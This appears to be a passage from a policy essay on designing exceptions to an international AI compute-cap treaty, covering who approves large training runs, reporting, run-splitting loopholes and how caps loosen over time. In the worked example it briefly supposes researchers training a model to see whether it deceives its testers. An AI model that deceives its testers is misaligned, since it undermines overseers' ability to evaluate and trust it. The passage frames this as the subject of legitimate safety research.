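The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. The lower the cap, the more models need exceptions. A model trained with as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 would need an exception under the MIRI draft, but Miotti and Aguirre would allow it without one.

Al Ramiah and colleagues call their 2025 plan a "Global Compute Pause Button". According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), they would enforce the cap with chip registries, licences and other measures. The paper says this plan and other international proposals depend on technology that isn't ready, such as reliable meters on chips and cryptographic proof of what a developer trained.

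### What to restrict, and what to permit outright

The drafts leave many details of their exceptions open, so most of the suggestions below are inferences from the sanctions record. No government or research group has proposed them as a package.

A drafter first has to decide what the agreement restricts, and then make each exception cover every restriction that would block the permitted work. Under the MIRI draft, a cancer institute with permission to train a large model might still have to wait for its chips, because the technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips and receive 14 days' notice, although sales between member states have a presumption of approval. An exception that covers only the training may be useless, just as permission to pay for unloading pipes is useless if the pipes can't be imported. The institute's exception should cover the training, the chips and any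 restricted research together.

The next choice is what to permit outright. A published list of permitted activities helps cautious data centres, which might otherwise turn away lawful customers, much as banks turn away charities. The list should state that it gives only examples, so that data centres don't treat everything else as forbidden.

### Purpose, operator, quantity or facility

Quantity is the easiest basis for an exception because inspectors can estimate it before training starts. They multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed in actual use, and the time. For 16 H100s at low numerical precision, over 7.3 days, this gives:

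16 × (2 × 10^15 operations a second) × 50% × 630,000 seconds ≈ 10^22 FLOP

Purpose is much harder to check. An inspector can read the training data, and the MIRI draft restricts large runs to approved techniques, but a model that learns to answer doctors' questions may learn to do many other things too. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher 2025) acknowledges that telling benign AI work from dangerous work is a challenge. An exception could still include purpose as an extra condition, for example by allowing a hospital to train a diagnostic model but not to sell it as a general assistant.

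An exception for particular operators would resemble the list of aid providers in Resolution 2664. Governments know their universities and health services, so such a list would be quick to apply. But a university's good reputation does not protect its model from theft. The largest AI companies would have a strong claim to a place on the list because they have the most experience with safety testing, but they also have the most to gain from going further than the exception allows. Small newcomers would be left out, like charities outside any UN appeal.

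An AI agreement could also follow the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for approved facilities by allowing experiments above the cap only in a few supervised data centres, and barring trained models from leaving them. This seems the best way to permit safety research, which often involves studying a dangerous model but doesn't require releasing it. The MIRI draft already puts large clusters in declared facilities, so inspectors would be there anyway.

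### Who rules on borderline cases, and what silence means

Under the MIRI draft, the American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing any run above 10^22 FLOP. The draft sets no deadline and does not require them to give reasons, so either inspector can place an indefinite hold on a run by not signing. This is worse for the applicant than the 1718 Committee's rules.

If a council with two members requires both votes, either government can block the other's projects, and if it requires only one, either can approve its own. The technical body could instead decide when they disagree, and its decision could stand unless both governments object. Neither government could then block a medical model on its own. They might accept this for modest runs, but probably not for the largest ones, where each would worry about what the other was building.

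The agreement should also specify what happens if nobody answers a request for an exception. Under the procedure for Iraq's Goods Review List, silence meant approval. The MIRI draft's "presumption of approval" guides how officials decide but doesn't cover what happens if they don't. Approval by silence is reasonable where a mistake would be easy to correct, but it would be reckless for a model far above the cap, since an overworked office could approve one by accident.

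If silence means refusal, a government can obstruct requests by keeping the technical body understaffed. The MIRI draft allows this because the Executive Council adopts the budget by consensus. A second panel could reduce this risk by taking over any overdue request.

### What developers report, and how an exception ends

The MIRI draft requires the report on a training run above 10^22 FLOP to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. If a hospital is doing the run, the data may be patient records. The draft allows reviewers to read them on site, with a log of who looked at what, and forbids inspectors from taking data away. Some hospitals would still not want American and Chinese officials reading their records.

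The draft requires no report for training runs below 10^22 FLOP. If the cap were higher, such as 10^25, a short declaration would be sensible for the larger permitted runs. The declaration could name the developer, the facility, the planned compute and any earlier model the new one builds on. Without the last item, nobody could tell whether several small runs were parts of one large run.

If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the technical body can pause a single run or a whole class of runs until it considers them safe. This power is necessary, but an open-ended pause can become another kind of hold. The agreement could let the technical body act at once and have each pause lapse after, say, 14 days unless the body renews it with written reasons. A developer can save a copy of a half-trained model and continue later, so a short pause delays the work and costs money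 but doesn't destroy what has been done.

Developers would also need a way to get a binding answer in advance on whether their work is allowed, because a mistake could have worse consequences than it does under sanctions. A charity that misreads Resolution 2664 risks a fine or a criminal case. Under the MIRI draft, anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, and if other measures fail, member states may respond with sabotage or military strikes on the hardware. The draft has an office that answers researchers' questions about the limits on research, but sets no deadline for the answers.

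### A worked example with a cap of 10^25 FLOP

Suppose an agreement permits any training up to 10^25 FLOP and requires consent above that. The cap and the three projects are invented, although Al Ramiah and colleagues chose the same number for their ban.

| Project | Compute of each run | Total that counts | Does it need consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A medical model | 3×10^24 | 3×10^24 | No |
| A safety experiment | 2×10^25 | 2×10^25 | Yes |
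| A developer's 20 successive runs on one model | 5×10^24 | 10^26 | Yes, from the third run |

The medical model uses 3×10^24 FLOP, or 30% of the allowance, so its developer can start without asking permission. The same rule would allow a general-purpose chatbot trained with that much compute, which is about what DeepSeek-V3 took. A drafter who finds that alarming should lower the cap rather than limit the allowance to medical models, because that limit would be hard to enforce.

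The safety experiment needs consent despite its good purpose. Researchers might want to train a model at twice the cap to see whether it deceives its testers. If their worry is right, they will have built a deceptive model that is larger than the agreement allows. They would have a good case for permission to do this in a supervised facility, provided the model stays there. The cap does not apply if they only want to test an existing model, because they aren't training anything.

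The third developer wants to train a model with 10^26 FLOP, ten times the cap. It trains for 5×10^24 FLOP, half the cap, then saves the model, calls the run finished, and starts the next run from the saved copy. If the cap applies to each run separately, all 20 runs are legal and the developer ends up with the prohibited model. If the cap applies to the runs' combined total, the second run reaches it exactly and the third needs consent.

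The rule should add up all the training that went into a model, rather than everything a developer trains. Twenty hospitals that each train an unrelated model with 5×10^24 FLOP use 10^26 in total, but none of their models exceeds the cap. The count should follow a model from one owner to the next, or a developer could avoid the cap by giving each run to a different subsidiary. If someone merges separately trained models, the count should include the compute used to train each of them.

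Adding up compute across training runs can put harmless projects over the cap. If a hospital takes an open model trained with 2×10^25 FLOP before the agreement and trains it slightly more on X-rays, the total exceeds the cap from the first step. The MIRI draft avoids this by setting a separate limit for further training. A similar rule could ignore the original 2×10^25 FLOP and allow the hospital up to, say, 10^24 FLOP of new training in total across all later runs.

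The MIRI draft does not clearly prevent developers from splitting a large training run into smaller ones. It forbids states to divide or move chips to escape monitoring, and it restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. But it defines a training run without specifying whether successive runs on the same model count as one. A developer might try 100 unreported runs just below 10^22 FLOP to approach the cap of 10^24. Those runs would take about two years on 16 H100s, so in practice the limit on unmonitored chips provides much of the protection.

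### How a fixed cap loosens

A compute cap becomes weaker as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^25 FLOP two years from now would produce a model as capable as one trained with 9×10^25 FLOP today.

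The table also shows a rate of 6, to illustrate how much depends on this estimate.

| Years after the agreement | Equivalent of 10^25 FLOP in today's terms, at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 10^25 |
| 1 | 3×10^25 | 6×10^25 |
| 2 | 9×10^25 | 3.6×10^26 |
| 3 | 2.7×10^26 | 2.2×10^27 |

At the faster rate, a permitted run after three years would be equivalent to a run of more than 10^27 FLOP today, the level at which Miotti and Aguirre would ban training. Even the medical model, at 3×10^24 FLOP, would be equivalent to a run at today's cap after about 13 months at the slower rate or eight months at the faster one.

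Nobody knows what the rate would be under an agreement. The estimate of 3 is an average over past years, and progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of normal progress. The MIRI draft restricts research on training methods partly to slow such progress. If that worked, the cap would loosen more slowly than in the table. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned that AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

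Someone therefore has to lower the cap, and the decision rule matters here too. In the MIRI draft, the Director-General can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. If either the United States or China refuses, the old, looser cap returns. The draft also schedules a review conference every three years, by which time a fixed cap would have loosened 27-fold at the slower rate. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) expects any standard to need revision within a year or two.

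An agreement could reverse the default by lowering the cap automatically, for example by dividing it by three each year unless the Council agrees to stop. The technical body could correct the rate after testing new models, and developers could plan for the schedule. But the cap can't keep falling for long. A cap of 10^25 would fall to 10^22 in a little over six years, and 16 chips can do that much in a week. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued.

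An agreement could also measure the model instead of the compute. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies agree on limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions (The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*). A more efficient training method would reach such a limit with less compute, so the limit would not loosen the way a compute limit does. OpenAI then proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems (News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)).

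Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be. The LessWrong forum post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) also describes a measurement problem. Anthropic's models divide text into smaller pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per piece and would make them look closer to any fixed limit. Even with a corrected measure, a hospital could only estimate the perplexity of a model it had not yet trained. It may be better to use compute to decide who has to ask for consent, and perplexity during training to decide when to stop.

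### How far the comparison with aid holds

The argument about political holds also applies well to an AI agreement. A Chinese cancer model could be held up, like the 17 aid projects of 2025, while the two governments argue about tariffs or chip exports. A standing exception would remove that leverage and let a research group hire staff and reserve chips without wondering whether an inspector will sign off.

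Checking is also easier in some ways than it was in North Korea. A large cluster is expensive and hard to hide, inspectors can stay in the building, and they can stop a run before it finishes.

But a mistake under an AI agreement could do much more damage than one under sanctions. If a listed ministry steals a shipment of pumps, it gets only those pumps, while someone who steals a trained model can copy the file without limit. Later checks can stop a dishonest charity from making another payment, but punishing a developer doesn't recover a dangerous model that has leaked.

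It is also harder to know which AI developers and models to trust. The UN and the Red Cross have delivered aid for decades, and rice and medicine have fairly obvious uses. An AI developer may be a new company, and its model may turn out to have abilities that nobody intended. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they say that no one can confidently predict, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. A developer could therefore describe its purpose accurately and still produce a dangerous model.

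Later checks could be weak too. The MIRI draft models its challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. But the draft requires the whole Executive Council to agree before an inspection can start, so the United States or China could block one at its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by having each country run its own verification.

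The harm from delay also differs. People can die when water systems arrive late, whereas delaying a large training run mostly costs money, though a late medical model could also lead to deaths. This makes prior consent easier to justify for large runs than for steel pipes. How much easier depends on how dangerous one thinks the models are. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable, while many people who put the risk far lower would accept more mistakes to have fewer delays.

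### A mixed design

These differences point to a standing exception for smaller runs and prior consent for larger ones, with a technical body deciding by a deadline. With the invented cap of 10^25 FLOP, the rules could look like this:

| Total training of the model | Who decides | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^25 FLOP | The developer, who declares runs above 10^23 | No answer needed |
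| Between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP | A technical panel, by majority, within 30 days | Approval if the model stays in a supervised facility, otherwise refusal |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | Both governments, after advice from the panel | Refusal |

Work on the medical model could start as soon as its developer had filed a declaration. The safety researchers would apply to the panel and have an answer within a month, and no single government could hold up their application. The developer with 20 runs would have to stop after the second run and explain what it was doing.

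The United States and China would keep their veto over the largest runs, because they would probably not sign otherwise. They could still place holds for political reasons, but only on projects where there is also a serious reason for caution. If governments choose the panel's members for their loyalty, its majority votes on the middle band will reflect the same politics as a veto.

Developers would have a reason to stay just below the cap, and many would plan runs of 9.9×10^24 FLOP. This would be legal and not necessarily bad, since it keeps models small. But if the cap starts too high or loosens over time, the models just below it would be dangerous and nobody would have reviewed them.

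An expiry date could help with that. The time limit on the first Somali exception may have made banks slower to adapt, but the case for a time limit is stronger for compute, because an exception that is safe this year may not be safe in three years. If renewal needed the consent of both governments, though, either could end the exception by doing nothing, and every permitted project would depend on the next summit. It would be safer for the exception to continue automatically at a lower cap, so that a disagreement tightens the rules without stopping all research.
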